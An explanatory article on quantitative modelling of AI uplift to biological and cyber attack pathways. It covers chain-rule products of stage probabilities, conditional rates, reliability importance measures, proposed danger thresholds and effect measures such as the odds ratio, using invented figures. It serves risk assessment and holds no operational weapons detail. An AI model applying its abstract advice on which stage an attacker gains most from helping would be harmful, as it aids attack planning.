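# How AI uplift at single stages of a weapons pathway changes the overall chance of success

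## Multiplying stage probabilities along a weapons pathway

A weapons pathway is the ordered series of stages that an attacker must pass for an attack to succeed. Analysts who study the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly use some version of four stages: planning, acquisition of materials and equipment, production, and delivery. They want to know how much an AI system, typically a chatbot, would help a person at each stage, and how that help would change the chance of a completed attack. Experiments can measure help at a single stage, but decisions about releasing or restricting a model depend on the chance of a completed attack. Because an attacker who fails at any stage fails altogether, that chance is the product of the chances of passing each stage.

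Most of the experiments are uplift trials, in which researchers give an AI system to one group of people, withhold it from a comparable group, and compare the results. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners of such randomised trials and describes the trials as a growing influence on decisions about AI.

### Why analysts cut an attack into stages

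Researchers cannot ethically measure the overall chance of success by helping volunteers through every stage, because they would be helping to make a weapon. They use safe stand-in tasks instead. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends this but warns that success on a stand-in task does not always predict success on the real one.

Past attacks don't provide an overall probability of success either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which tries to derive common danger thresholds for AI companies, puts the modern rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero. Any overall probability for such an attack is therefore a structured guess that can't be checked against the historical record. Overall success is easier to measure for computer intrusion, because testers can build a simulated corporate network, have an AI system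 attempt all 32 steps of an attack, and count the complete runs.

For physical weapons, trials test parts of the pathway rather than the whole. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed early studies of language models and found that the studies covered access to information and planning, with no experiment linking better information to success at later stages. They called for analysis of the whole chain. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices in a laboratory over eight weeks. But the study left out acquisition and laboratory setup, and participants worked on separate tasks rather than one continuous project.

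An expert who has no idea how often a whole attack would succeed may still have a defensible view on one step of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method of the research organisation SaferAI, divides the pathway until an expert can estimate each step. It also acknowledges two drawbacks. Narrow steps leave out ways of succeeding that a broad judgment would have implicitly covered. Two experts may also picture different mechanisms for neighbouring steps, in which case the combined figure does not match any attack that either had in mind.

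In this calculation, a stage is a step that the attacker either passes or fails, and must pass to succeed. Its stage probability, p, is the chance of passing it, given that the attacker has passed all the earlier stages. The baseline is the value of a probability without the AI system, and uplift is the change from the baseline when the attacker has access to the system.

Each comparison needs to define "without." In the trial by Hong and colleagues, researchers blocked AI tools for the comparison group but let it use search engines, videos and textbooks, and read forums without posting. OpenAI's published threshold for "High" biological capability instead uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. People also use "uplift" loosely for a change in a score, such as a grade for a written plan. A grade has to be converted into a chance of success before it can be multiplied with other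 probabilities.

### The chain rule

Let A stand for passing planning and B for passing acquisition. The conditional probability of B given A, written Pr(B | A), is by definition the probability of both divided by the probability of A. Multiplying both sides by Pr(A) gives

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B | A).

Now let C stand for passing production. Treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the same rule to it: Pr(A and B and C) = Pr(A and B) × Pr(C | A and B). One more round brings in delivery, D. The pathway probability, P, is the chance of passing all four stages:

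P = Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) × Pr(C | A and B) × Pr(D | A and B and C) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

The derivation doesn't require the stages to be independent. Anterola and colleagues make the same point about their own model, explaining that the product is exact because each factor is conditional on success at the earlier stages.

For example, suppose the four stage probabilities are 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, and there are 1,000 attempts.

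| Stage | Stage probability (p) | Attempts that pass, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 500 |
| Acquisition | 0.4 | 200 |
| Production | 0.1 | 20 |
| Delivery | 0.2 | 4 |

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives P = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4%, which means four attempts in 1,000 succeed on average. These probabilities were made up for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for any real weapon or attacker. The worked examples that follow use them as the baseline.

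Analysts can divide a pathway into stages wherever is convenient. If an analyst split production into two sub-stages with probabilities 0.25 and 0.4, their product would still be 0.1 and P would still be 0.004, so it does little harm that schemes differ in length. OpenAI uses five stages for biological threats, Anterola and colleagues adapt that scheme into six, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), an assessment of a single biological AI model, uses seven.

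The number of stages does matter if the analyst divides the pathway incorrectly. Every extra factor below 1 lowers P, so including a step the attacker could skip, or counting the same failure at two stages, makes the attack look harder than it is. Murray and colleagues tell modellers to avoid both mistakes.

### Conditional rates and ordinary rates

The product of the stage probabilities is exact when each one is the probability of passing that stage given that the attacker has passed all the earlier stages. Suppose that 100 volunteers try two exercises and 40 pass each one. If the results are unrelated, about 16 people pass both, as 0.4 × 0.4 predicts. If the same 40 people pass both exercises, the number is 40, and if no one who passes one exercise passes the other, it is zero. The two pass rates are compatible with all three outcomes. To distinguish them, an experimenter would also need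 to publish the pass rate on the second exercise among those who passed the first, which is 0.4, 1 or 0 respectively.

The range is just as wide with four stages. If 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 were ordinary pass rates, each measured on a different group of people, the chance of passing all four stages could be anywhere from zero to 0.1, the rate at the hardest stage. The top of that range is 25 times the product of the four rates.

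Multiplying the success rates for each task underestimated overall success in a study by Hong and colleagues, whose main outcome was success at three core tasks. In the group without AI, 42 of 76 people (55%) succeeded at the first task, and the published differences and ratios imply 14 successes (18%) at the second and 9 (12%) at the third. The product of these rates is 1.2%, or about one person in 76, but five people (6.6%) completed all three.

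Using conditional rates closes the gap. Only the 42 people who succeeded at the first task could attempt the third, and 9 of them (21%) succeeded. Of those 9, five (56%) also succeeded at the second task, compared with the ordinary rate of 18%. Multiplying in that order gives 42/76 × 9/42 × 5/9 = 5/76, which is necessarily the share of people who succeeded at all three tasks. Only five people did, so the estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 3% to 14%. Even the low end is more than double the product of the ordinary rates.

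The most likely reason is that some participants were better at laboratory work, or more persistent, and they kept succeeding. Attackers would differ in the same way, and those who reach production would already have planned competently and obtained what they need. A trial that gives production tasks to ordinary volunteers measures production success among people who have not been filtered by those earlier stages. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most studies of this kind will recruit college students, and 81% of the participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues were undergraduates.

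Volunteers' results can understate or overstate an attacker's chances. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts at each task, and nobody was trying to stop them. A real attacker would start production with whatever the earlier stages had yielded, which might be poor. The size of the bias is unknown until somebody measures success among people who have come through the earlier stages.

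Because each stage probability is conditional on passing the earlier stages, uplift at one stage can lower the probability at the next. Suppose AI advice helps weaker attackers pass planning, so that 80 in 100 pass instead of 50. Of the original 50, 20 also pass acquisition, a probability of 0.4. If only 6 of the 30 additional attackers do, the total is 26 of 80, and the probability of passing acquisition falls to 0.325 even though AI made no attacker worse at it.

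Better work at an early stage can also raise the chances of success at later ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies SaferAI's method to computer attacks, treats some preparatory steps as certain to succeed. Attackers can still prepare well or badly, though, and better preparation raises the chances at later steps. Holding the other stage probabilities fixed while one changes is therefore an assumption, often a reasonable one, that does not follow from the chain rule.

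### From one attempt to yearly harm

P describes a single attempt. To compare risks, or to set a limit on them, analysts place it in a larger formula:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × P × harm per success.

With five attempts a year and P = 0.004, the expected number of successes is 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. If each success caused 1,000 units of harm (deaths, say, or millions of dollars), the expected harm would be 20 units a year. These figures are also invented.

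AI could change any of the three terms. If it doubled the number of attempts and left P unchanged, expected harm would rise from 20 to 40, the same as if it had doubled P. An uplift trial would not detect the extra attempts, because its participants have already agreed to try. Murray and colleagues split the first term into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, since AI might lead new people to try and also let existing attackers work faster. They acknowledge that the terms are not independent, because a better chance of success would probably attract more attackers, and their calculation does not include that link.

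Anterola and colleagues use the same three-term formula, sum it over different pathways, and subtract the baseline harm to find what AI adds. For computer attacks, they give values for every term. For biological attacks, they analyse only P, arguing that help at the easier stages changes little while the hardest stages stay hard, and they give no values for attempts or harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, takes the last step and converts a hypothetical test result into a yearly risk.

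### Where the simple product strains

When an attacker can choose between several routes through a stage, the probability for that stage should be the chance that at least one route works. If one route to acquisition works with probability 0.4 and a second, independent route works with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58. Using 0.58 instead of 0.4 for acquisition raises P in the example from 0.004 to 0.0058. Anterola and colleagues treat both acquisition and delivery this way, and note that including only one route for either stage understates the risk.

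Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Three independent tries at production, each with a 0.1 chance, give a 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 chance of at least one success, which raises P to about 0.011. Assuming independence overstates the gain, because a person who failed for lack of skill will probably fail again for the same reason. With either alternative routes or repeated attempts, the stage probabilities can still be multiplied, provided that p is the chance of passing the stage by any route and within all the tries the attacker can make, not the chance for one route or one try.

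Skills that carry over between stages are harder to handle. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two stages with probability 0.8, while the other half pass each with probability 0.2. The average at each stage is 0.5, and multiplying these averages gives 0.25, but the true chance of passing both is (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34. Murray and colleagues can include the attacker's skill in their model as a common cause of success at several steps. In their biological model, Anterola and colleagues estimate the stage probabilities separately for each type of attacker, from novices to state programmes. They leave open whether experts who supply conditional probabilities take the earlier successes into account.

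## How a gain at one stage changes the whole

Suppose an AI system helps an attacker at one stage and leaves the other three stage probabilities where they were. Write p for the baseline probability of that stage, p′ for the probability with AI, and Q for the product of the other three. The pathway probability is p × Q at baseline and P′ = p′ × Q with AI. Dividing gives

P′ / P = (p′ × Q) / (p × Q) = p′ / p,

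and subtracting gives

P′ − P = (p′ − p) × Q.

When the chance of success at one stage rises from p to p′, the chance for the whole pathway rises by the same ratio, R = p′/p, because Q, the other stages' probabilities multiplied together, cancels. The absolute gain for the whole pathway is the gain at that stage multiplied by Q, which is usually small because it is a product of several numbers below 1.

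### Ten points at each stage

Take the example pathway with P = 0.004 and add ten percentage points to one stage at a time.

| Stage | Baseline p | p with AI | Product of the other stages (Q) | P with AI | Absolute gain in P | Probability ratio (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.008 | 0.0048 | 0.08 points | 1.2 |
| Acquisition | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.1 points | 1.25 |
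| Production | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.4 points | 2 |
| Delivery | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.2 points | 1.5 |

The same ten-point gain adds 0.8 successes per 1,000 attempts if it occurs at planning and 4 if it occurs at production. Researchers who report such a gain therefore need to report the baseline as well, so that readers can tell whether the gain multiplies the chance of a completed attack by 1.2 or by 2.

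Ratios are simpler. Doubling any one of the four stage probabilities doubles P, from 0.004 to 0.008. Doubling takes 50 extra points at planning, 40 at acquisition, 20 at delivery and only 10 at production, but the arithmetic gives no hint of how hard those points are to win. Moving production from 0.1 to 0.2 could take one good piece of advice, or it could be beyond any chatbot. (The odds ratio is another way to compare gains at easy and hard stages, but it does not pass through the product unchanged.)

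### Ceilings

A probability can't exceed 1, so improving a stage with success probability p can multiply P by at most 1/p. In the example, this limit is 2 for planning, 2.5 for acquisition, 10 for production and 5 for delivery. A planning assistant can therefore at most double this attacker's chances, raising P to 0.8% if it makes planning certain to succeed. Making production certain would raise P to 4%.

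Making a stage certain to succeed has the same effect as removing it from the pathway, and the size of that effect depends on who is attacking. *Who Should We Fear More*, whose abstract describes an earlier chain model of biological risk, gives each actor a level of power and assumes that the chance of passing each independent step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Weak actors far outnumber strong ones in this model, but the likely perpetrator of an event is a strong one. When the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source, because a strong actor's chance of passing each step is already closer to 1 and has less room to rise. Removing a step multiplies the overall chance of success by 1.11 for a strong actor who passes it with probability 0.9, and by 10 for a weak actor who passes it with probability 0.1.

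Because expert time is scarce, Murray and colleagues do not ask experts to estimate uplift for steps in a computer attack whose baseline chance of success is above 85%. Even making such a step certain to succeed would multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

If modellers set the chance of success at a step to 100%, the largest possible uplift factor there is 1, so the formula cannot include any gain from AI at that step. In such cases, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* recommends entering the expected benefit of AI at a different step, for example as a better chance of getting past the target's defences.

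### The same quantity in reliability engineering

Reliability engineers used this structure long before anyone applied it to AI. In a series system, every component has to work for the machine to work, so the machine's reliability is the product of the component reliabilities. An attacker likewise has to pass every stage of the pathway, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage.

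Zygmund Birnbaum proposed a measure of component importance in 1969. Rausand's *Component Importance*, a set of slides that accompanies his textbook on system reliability, defines it as the partial derivative of system reliability with respect to one component's reliability, with the others held constant. For a pathway, the derivative of P with respect to one stage probability is Q, the factor that shrinks the absolute gain. Q is 0.008 for planning, 0.01 for acquisition, 0.04 for production and 0.02 for delivery. Because P is linear in each stage probability, the same factor applies whether the gain is one percentage point or fifty.

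In a series system of two components, Birnbaum's measure of each component's importance is the reliability of the other. The less reliable component therefore has the higher importance, and Rausand concludes that engineers should improve the weakest component. By the same reasoning, an attacker would do best to seek help at the hardest stage, if raising the chance of success by one percentage point takes about the same resources at every stage. Those resources may differ between stages, and Birnbaum's measure doesn't account for them.

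Improvement potential is the rise in system reliability if one component became perfect, which equals Birnbaum's measure times 1 − p. In the example, it is 0.4 percentage points for planning, 0.6 for acquisition, 3.6 for production and 1.6 for delivery. Rausand adds a "credible" version, which replaces perfection with the best value an engineer could realistically achieve. This version is more useful for AI, since few people expect a chatbot to make production certain to succeed. If the best realistic value for production were 0.3, the credible gain would be (0.3 − 0.1) × 0.04, or 0.8 percentage points.

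Risk achievement worth, the other measure, is the probability of an accident given that a particular fault has occurred, divided by the accident's ordinary probability. If the "accident" is a successful attack and the "fault" is an attacker passing a stage, the measure equals 1/p, the stage's ceiling.

Rausand warns that Birnbaum's definition requires independent components and does not hold when one cause can disable several at once. Conditional stage probabilities avoid part of this problem, but the derivative still holds the other stages fixed, and AI assistance may change them too.

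### Does a hard stage protect against help at an easy one?

Anterola and colleagues divide the barriers along a biological pathway into two kinds. Informational barriers occur mostly at planning and partly at a middle stage, while barriers of physical access or hands-on skill dominate at acquisition, later production and delivery. Using the product formula, they argue that even very large uplift at the informational stages may not substantially raise P as long as the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed.

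Whether that is right depends on how one measures the rise in P and on how much the informational stage can improve. In the table below, the probability of success in planning rises either from 0.9 to 1 or from 0.1 to 0.8. For the remaining stages, Q is either 0.008, as in the example, or 0.00008, which assumes that production and delivery are each a tenth as likely to succeed.

| Planning | Other stages | Successes per million attempts, baseline | With AI | Ratio | Extra successes per million |
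|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | As in the example | 7,200 | 8,000 | 1.11 | 800 |
| 0.9 to 1 | Much harder | 72 | 80 | 1.11 | 8 |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | As in the example | 800 | 6,400 | 8 | 5,600 |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | Much harder | 8 | 64 | 8 | 56 |

Making the physical stages harder can cut the number of extra successes from the same planning help by a factor of 100. But the relative increase in the chance of success is small only if planning was already almost certain to succeed. An attacker whose chance of planning successfully rises from 0.1 to 0.8 becomes eight times as likely to complete the attack, however difficult production and delivery are.

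The choice between the two measures depends on the harm at stake. Anterola and colleagues count the harm that AI adds as a difference, so the absolute gain is the right quantity for their purposes, and hard physical stages do keep it small. But it still has to be multiplied by the number of attempts and the harm per success. With five attempts a year and 1,000 units of harm per success, expected harm in the last row of the table rises from 0.04 to 0.32 units a year. With a million units per success, it rises from 40 to 320, so a low P is reassuring only if the harm per success is not correspondingly large.

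Anterola and colleagues also argue that the hardest stage sets a bound on P. This is correct, but P can be far below that bound. In the original example, P starts at 0.004 and cannot exceed 0.1, the probability of passing production, so certainty at the other three stages would multiply P by 25. Their comparison to a weakest link is misleading here, because strengthening a strong link does not strengthen a chain, whereas raising the probability of passing an easy stage does raise the product of the probabilities.

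A better defence of the claim is that attackers who pass planning only because of AI may do worse at later stages, so the overall chance of success would rise by a smaller ratio than the chance of passing planning. Suppose AI gets all 1,000 attackers in the original example through planning, instead of 500. If the 500 newcomers match the others at every later stage, successes rise from 4 to 8. If they are half as likely to pass production, they add 2 successes, and the ratio is 1.5. If none of them can do production work, successes stay at 4. Anterola and colleagues make separate estimates for each type of attacker, which accounts for differences between novices and experts but not for differences among novices. How far the newcomers would fall short is an empirical question that cannot be settled with the product formula.

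The protection that hard stages provide may also be temporary. Anterola and colleagues expect automation of design and laboratory work to turn some physical barriers into informational ones, and they treat this protection as an assumption that needs continued checking. Their proposed indicators include no test for delivery, so a change at that stage could go unnoticed.

### The proposed floor

A floor here is a minimum danger threshold that every company would share. For computer attacks, Anterola and colleagues can define the lowest floor by performance on the whole pathway. A model reaches it by completing the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, regardless of which stage the capability came from.

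For biological attacks no such test exists, so the floor relies on stage estimates. It has two conditions, which can be called the ratio condition and the bottleneck condition:

- The ratio condition requires the ratio P′/P to exceed a figure fixed in advance, for example 2, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios.
- The bottleneck condition requires the uplift to be concentrated at acquisition, later production and delivery, where the barriers are physical or depend on practised skill.

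The Monte Carlo simulation draws a value from the range experts give for each stage, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. A ratio above 2 at the 90th percentile means that more than a tenth of the results were above 2. The typical result could be well below 2, so the condition is cautious.

The ratio condition is also sensitive to how the computer draws the values. Suppose experts think the chance of passing production is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, and that AI doesn't change it. If the computer draws the baseline and AI-assisted values separately, a quarter of the draws will pair a baseline of 0.05 with an AI-assisted value of 0.15, giving a ratio of 3. The condition would then be met because of uncertainty alone. Drawing both values from the same expert, as Murray and colleagues do for all the factors in their model, reduces the problem, and asking experts for the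 ratio directly would remove it.

Anterola and colleagues add the bottleneck condition because they worry that informational gains that leave P unchanged would trigger a looser rule, which required uplift across several stages of any kind. The ratio condition already rules that out, because P′/P is 1 for such gains. The bottleneck condition instead excludes gains that do double P but come from planning. For instance, an attacker whose chance of passing planning went from 0.2 to 0.8 would be four times as likely to succeed overall, but this would not trigger the floor. Absolute gains don't justify the condition either, because from a given baseline a doubling adds the same number of successes whichever stage it comes from.

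The confusion probably comes from the word "saturated." Anterola and colleagues describe uplift at planning as large and near its ceiling because recent models score near the top of the available tests. This means newer models can add little over older ones, not that planning was easy before AI. Their baseline is the time before generative AI was available, so the ratio should still include the earlier gain at planning.

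The bottleneck condition makes more sense as a guard against unreliable inputs. Estimates of uplift at planning rest mainly on tests of knowledge, and people whom AI helps through planning may fail later. A gain at production or delivery has fewer later stages at which it could be lost. The condition would therefore be useful if the simulation included planning gains without anyone having checked that they carry through to later stages. But it can exclude a real gain. If planning rose from 0.5 to 1 and production from 0.1 to 0.15, P would triple, but the production gain alone would raise it only by a factor of 1.5. It is unclear whether that uplift counts as "concentrated" at the bottleneck. A clearer rule would hold the informational stages at their baselines and require the other stages alone to produce the twofold ratio, which they would not do in this case.

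Neither version can be triggered yet. Anterola and colleagues call their floor a target specification because it depends on estimates of uplift at the hard stages, which nobody has produced. They took the figure of 2 from trials in which Anthropic scored written protocols, and doubling a protocol's score is not the same as doubling the probability of success.

### Gains on one of several routes

The ratio passes through unchanged when it applies to a whole stage. If an attacker can pass a stage by several routes and AI helps with only one of them, part of the gain is lost. Anterola and colleagues give the stage probability for independent routes as

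p = 1 − ∏(1 − p_route),

where the product runs over all the routes.

The two acquisition routes from earlier, at 0.4 and 0.3, together gave a 0.58 chance of passing the stage. If AI doubles the stronger route to 0.8, that chance rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, and P rises from 0.0058 to 0.0086. The stage gains proportionally less than the route because some attackers who newly succeed by the stronger route would have got through by the other one anyway. At baseline, 48% of those who pass the stage (0.28/0.58) do so by the stronger route alone. The stage's proportional gain is the route's proportional gain multiplied by that share, so a 100% increase on the route becomes a 48% increase at the stage.

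The engineering advice reverses for a parallel system, where any one component is enough. Rausand finds that Birnbaum's measure is then highest for the most reliable component. Adding ten percentage points to the route with a 0.4 chance of success raises the stage's chance by 7 points, while adding ten to the 0.3 route raises it by 6. An attacker who has to choose where to get help therefore gains most at the hardest stage of the pathway, on the easiest route within that stage.

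Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that alternative routes weaken the bottleneck argument. If the chance of acquisition is 0.58 instead of 0.4, any gain at another stage adds more successes in absolute terms. The same help at planning, for example, adds 45% more successes than it would at 0.4. But acquisition itself has less room to improve, so help there can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1.72, down from 2.5.

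AI might also open a route that did not exist before. That route has no meaningful ratio of its own because its baseline is zero, but its effect on the stage can still be calculated. Adding a third route with a 0.2 chance of success raises the chance of acquisition from 0.58 to 0.664, a ratio of about 1.14.

Repeated tries also reduce the effect of a gain. With three independent tries at production, doubling the chance of success per try from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the chance of completing the stage from 0.271 to 0.488, a ratio of 1.8. An experiment that measured success on a single try would overstate the ratio for an attacker who can keep trying.

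The formula assumes that the attacker can attempt every route. Murray and colleagues also model cases in which taking one route closes off the others, for instance because a second attempt would risk exposure. An attacker who picks the better of the two acquisition routes then has a stage probability of 0.4, and doubling that route's probability doubles the stage probability. Doubling the weaker route's probability, from 0.3 to 0.6, makes it the better choice and gives a stage ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

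Whole pathways can also be alternatives to each other. If one pathway has P = 0.004 and an independent one has P = 0.012, doubling the first multiplies the chance that at least one succeeds by only about 1.25. But Murray and colleagues advise computing steps that both pathways share once, outside the formula for alternatives, so doubling the chance of success at a shared planning stage doubles the total chance.

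## Four ways to state a gain and carry it to another baseline

The probability ratio that carries over from one stage to the whole pathway is the attacker's, at the attacker's own baseline. Trials measure volunteers, who usually start from a different baseline. To apply a trial result to an attacker, an analyst therefore has to assume that some measure of the gain stays the same when the baseline changes. Four measures are common choices, and the resulting estimates can differ by a factor of more than ten.

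Take a trial in which 20% of people pass a stage without AI and 40% pass it with AI. Researchers could report the result in any of these ways:

- The absolute gain, δ = p′ − p, is 20 percentage points. Epidemiologists call it the risk difference.
- The probability ratio, R = p′/p, is 2. Epidemiologists call it the risk ratio or relative risk.
- The odds ratio, θ, compares odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p). They rise from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so θ is 2.67.
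- The failure ratio, φ = (1 − p′)/(1 − p), compares the people who fail. With AI 60% fail, and without it 80% do, so φ is 0.75. A smaller φ means a bigger gain. Epidemiologists call it the survival ratio, because the event they count is often a death.

The choice of measure affects how people react to a result. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) cites two studies in which doctors' willingness to treat a patient depended on which measure they saw. The choice also affects what an analyst predicts for people who weren't in the trial.

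### From a trial to a new baseline

To carry a gain to a new baseline p, an analyst assumes that one measure keeps its trial value and solves its definition for p′, the probability with AI. For the odds ratio θ, the analyst multiplies the baseline odds by θ to get the odds with AI, θp/(1 − p), then divides those odds by one plus the odds to get p′ = θp/(1 − p + θp).

| Measure held constant | Trial value | Formula for p′ | Baseline of 1% | Baseline of 60% |
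|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain (δ) | +20 points | p + δ | 21% | 80% |
| Probability ratio (R) | 2 | Rp | 2% | 120% (impossible) |
| Odds ratio (θ) | 2.67 | θp/(1 − p + θp) | 2.6% | 80% |
| Failure ratio (φ) | 0.75 | 1 − φ(1 − p) | 25.8% | 70% |

The 120% is impossible because the risk ratio for a stage with a 60% baseline cannot exceed 1.67. Statisticians meet the same problem when they model the risk ratio across many trials. Bakbergenuly, Hoaglin and Kulinskaya (2019) note in *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* that such models need extra care to keep every estimated probability between 0 and 1.

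The two 80% figures agree because a rise in success from 60% to 80% cuts failure from 40% to 20%, the reverse of the trial's rise in success from 20% to 40%. The odds ratio treats success and failure symmetrically, so it has the same size in both cases.

At the 1% baseline, P would rise by a factor of 2 if R is constant, 2.6 if θ is constant, 21 if δ is constant and almost 26 if φ is constant. The spread is smaller at production in the example pathway, where the baseline is 0.1 and P starts at 0.004. Applying the trial result there raises the probability of success at production to 0.2 if R is constant (P = 0.008), 0.229 if θ is constant (P = 0.0091), 0.3 if δ is constant (P = 0.012) and 0.325 if φ is constant (P = 0.013).

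Constant R gives the lowest of these answers only because the trial had a higher baseline than the target. If a trial instead finds a rise from 1% to 2% and an analyst carries it to a baseline of 40%, constant R gives the largest answer, 80%. Constant θ gives 57%, and constant δ or φ gives about 41%. An analyst who wants a cautious estimate therefore can't use the same scale everywhere.

The measures also differ when a baseline is zero. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, R and θ are undefined, but δ and φ can still be calculated. If the attacker's baseline is zero, holding R or θ constant implies that AI makes no difference, however large its effect in the trial. Holding δ constant implies that a fifth of such attackers would now pass, and holding φ constant implies that a quarter would.

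### Converting one measure into another

Converting between the measures requires the baseline p, so an odds ratio published without its baseline is of little use for a pathway calculation. With D = 1 − p + θp, the ratios are R = θ/D and φ = 1/D, so θ = R/φ. The absolute gain is p(R − 1), which also equals (1 − p)(1 − φ). In the trial, θ = 2.67 and D = 1.33, so R = 2.

A common mistake is to read an odds ratio as a probability ratio. The two are close when success is rare, because D is then close to 1. At a 60% baseline, θ = 2.67 corresponds to R = 1.33, so multiplying P by 2.67 gives twice the right answer. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, looked for this gap in trials that five leading medical journals published in 2008. Of 193 trials with a yes-or-no main outcome, 24 reported an odds ratio, and in five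 of those it differed from the probability ratio by more than 100%. The mistake is rare in that sample, mostly because few trials reported odds ratios. It is a real risk in uplift studies, where success rates above 10% are common.

Different measures can give different answers about which group gained more. Suppose one group goes from 20% to 40% and another goes from 60% to 80%. By the probability ratio, the weaker group gained more (2 against 1.33). By the failure ratio, the stronger group gained more, because AI turned half of its failures into successes but only a quarter of the weaker group's. The absolute gains are equal, and so are the odds ratios. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* shows the same conflict in data on deaths after COVID-19 and on bankruptcy after melanoma treatment. It also proves that when the relative risks of survival and of death agree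 on which group benefits most, the risk difference and the odds ratio agree with them. The claim that AI helps novices more than experts therefore holds on all four measures if it holds for both R and φ, and otherwise depends on which measure is used.

### What would keep each measure constant

A formula for applying a gain to a new baseline is only as reliable as the assumption that its measure of the gain stays constant. Each measure would stay constant if AI helped in a particular way.

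**A fixed share of failures.** Of every 100 people in the trial, 80 would fail without AI, and AI turns 20 of those failures into successes. That share, a quarter, is 1 − φ. If it is the same in every population, φ is constant. At a 1% baseline, 99 people in 100 would fail without AI, about 25 of them would succeed with it, and the overall success rate would be 25.8%. *Applying results from clinical trials* applies the same calculation to tranexamic acid, a drug given to bleeding patients. In its hypothetical trial, six in ten untreated patients die and four in ten treated patients die, so the drug saves a third of those who would otherwise have died. Colnet and colleagues use the example of Russian roulette, which kills one in six of the people who would otherwise have lived, whatever their other risks, so its survival ratio is 5/6 at every baseline.

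This account assumes that AI never causes someone to fail who would have passed without it. More importantly, it assumes that the chance of rescue is unrelated to how close the person was to passing unaided. The second assumption is doubtful for skilled work, where someone who narrowly fails is presumably easier to help than someone who lacks nearly all the necessary skills.

**A shift in skill.** Suppose a person's chance of passing is given by the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is skill minus difficulty. The logarithm of the odds is then s. If AI adds the same amount to everyone's s, it multiplies each person's odds by the same number, θ. An odds ratio of 2.67 corresponds to 0.98 units of skill. On this scale, going from 1% to 2.6% is the same improvement as going from 20% to 40%. People near the middle of the curve gain the most percentage points, because a small shift in skill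 barely changes the chance of passing at either end.

**AI removes one obstacle.** Suppose that to pass a stage, people must get past one obstacle, which half manage, and get everything else right, which 40% manage. If the two are independent, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% pass. AI that removes the obstacle raises this to 40%. At a harder stage with the same obstacle, where only 2% get everything else right, AI raises the pass rate from 1% to 2%. R is 2 at both stages because AI has in effect removed the same sub-stage from each.

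This story also explains why the 60% baseline goes wrong. If half of people fail the obstacle, at most half can pass the stage. A population in which 60% pass unaided must find the obstacle easier, which contradicts the assumption that its difficulty is fixed.

**A fixed slice of the population.** A constant absolute gain, here 20 percentage points, is harder to justify. AI would have to turn about a fifth of failures into successes at a 1% baseline, half of them at 60%, and all of them at 80%. This could happen if a fifth of every population lacked only what AI supplies, but it is difficult to see why that would be true both where almost everyone fails and where most people pass.

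### Pooling two groups changes the odds ratio

The odds ratio has a peculiarity that matters for reading trials and for the dispute among statisticians. Suppose a trial has 100 novices and 100 practised people in the AI group, and the same numbers in the comparison group. AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by 9.

| Group | Pass without AI | Pass with AI | δ | R | θ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
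| Novices | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | +40 points | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Practised | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 | +40 points | 1.8 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 140 of 200 | +40 points | 2.33 | 5.44 | 0.43 |

The odds ratio θ is 9 in each group but 5.44 for both together. Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups, with positive weights that add up to 1. The odds ratio is not collapsible, because any weighted average of 9 and 9 is 9. The absolute gain is collapsible, with each group weighted by its size. R is also collapsible, with each group weighted by its share of the baseline successes, here 1/6 and 5/6, and so is φ, with each group weighted by its share of the baseline failures.

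The overall odds ratio can differ from the odds ratio within each subgroup even in a randomized trial with balanced groups. Colnet and colleagues give a hypothetical drug trial in which the odds ratio is about 6 among women, about 6 among everyone else and 3.9 overall (they print the inverses, 0.167, 0.166 and 0.26). This happens because the relationship between odds and probability is curved. In the AI example, half the people have a 10% chance of passing without AI and half have a 50% chance, for an average of 30%. Multiplying each person's odds by nine raises the average to 70%, whereas a person who started at 30% would reach 79%.

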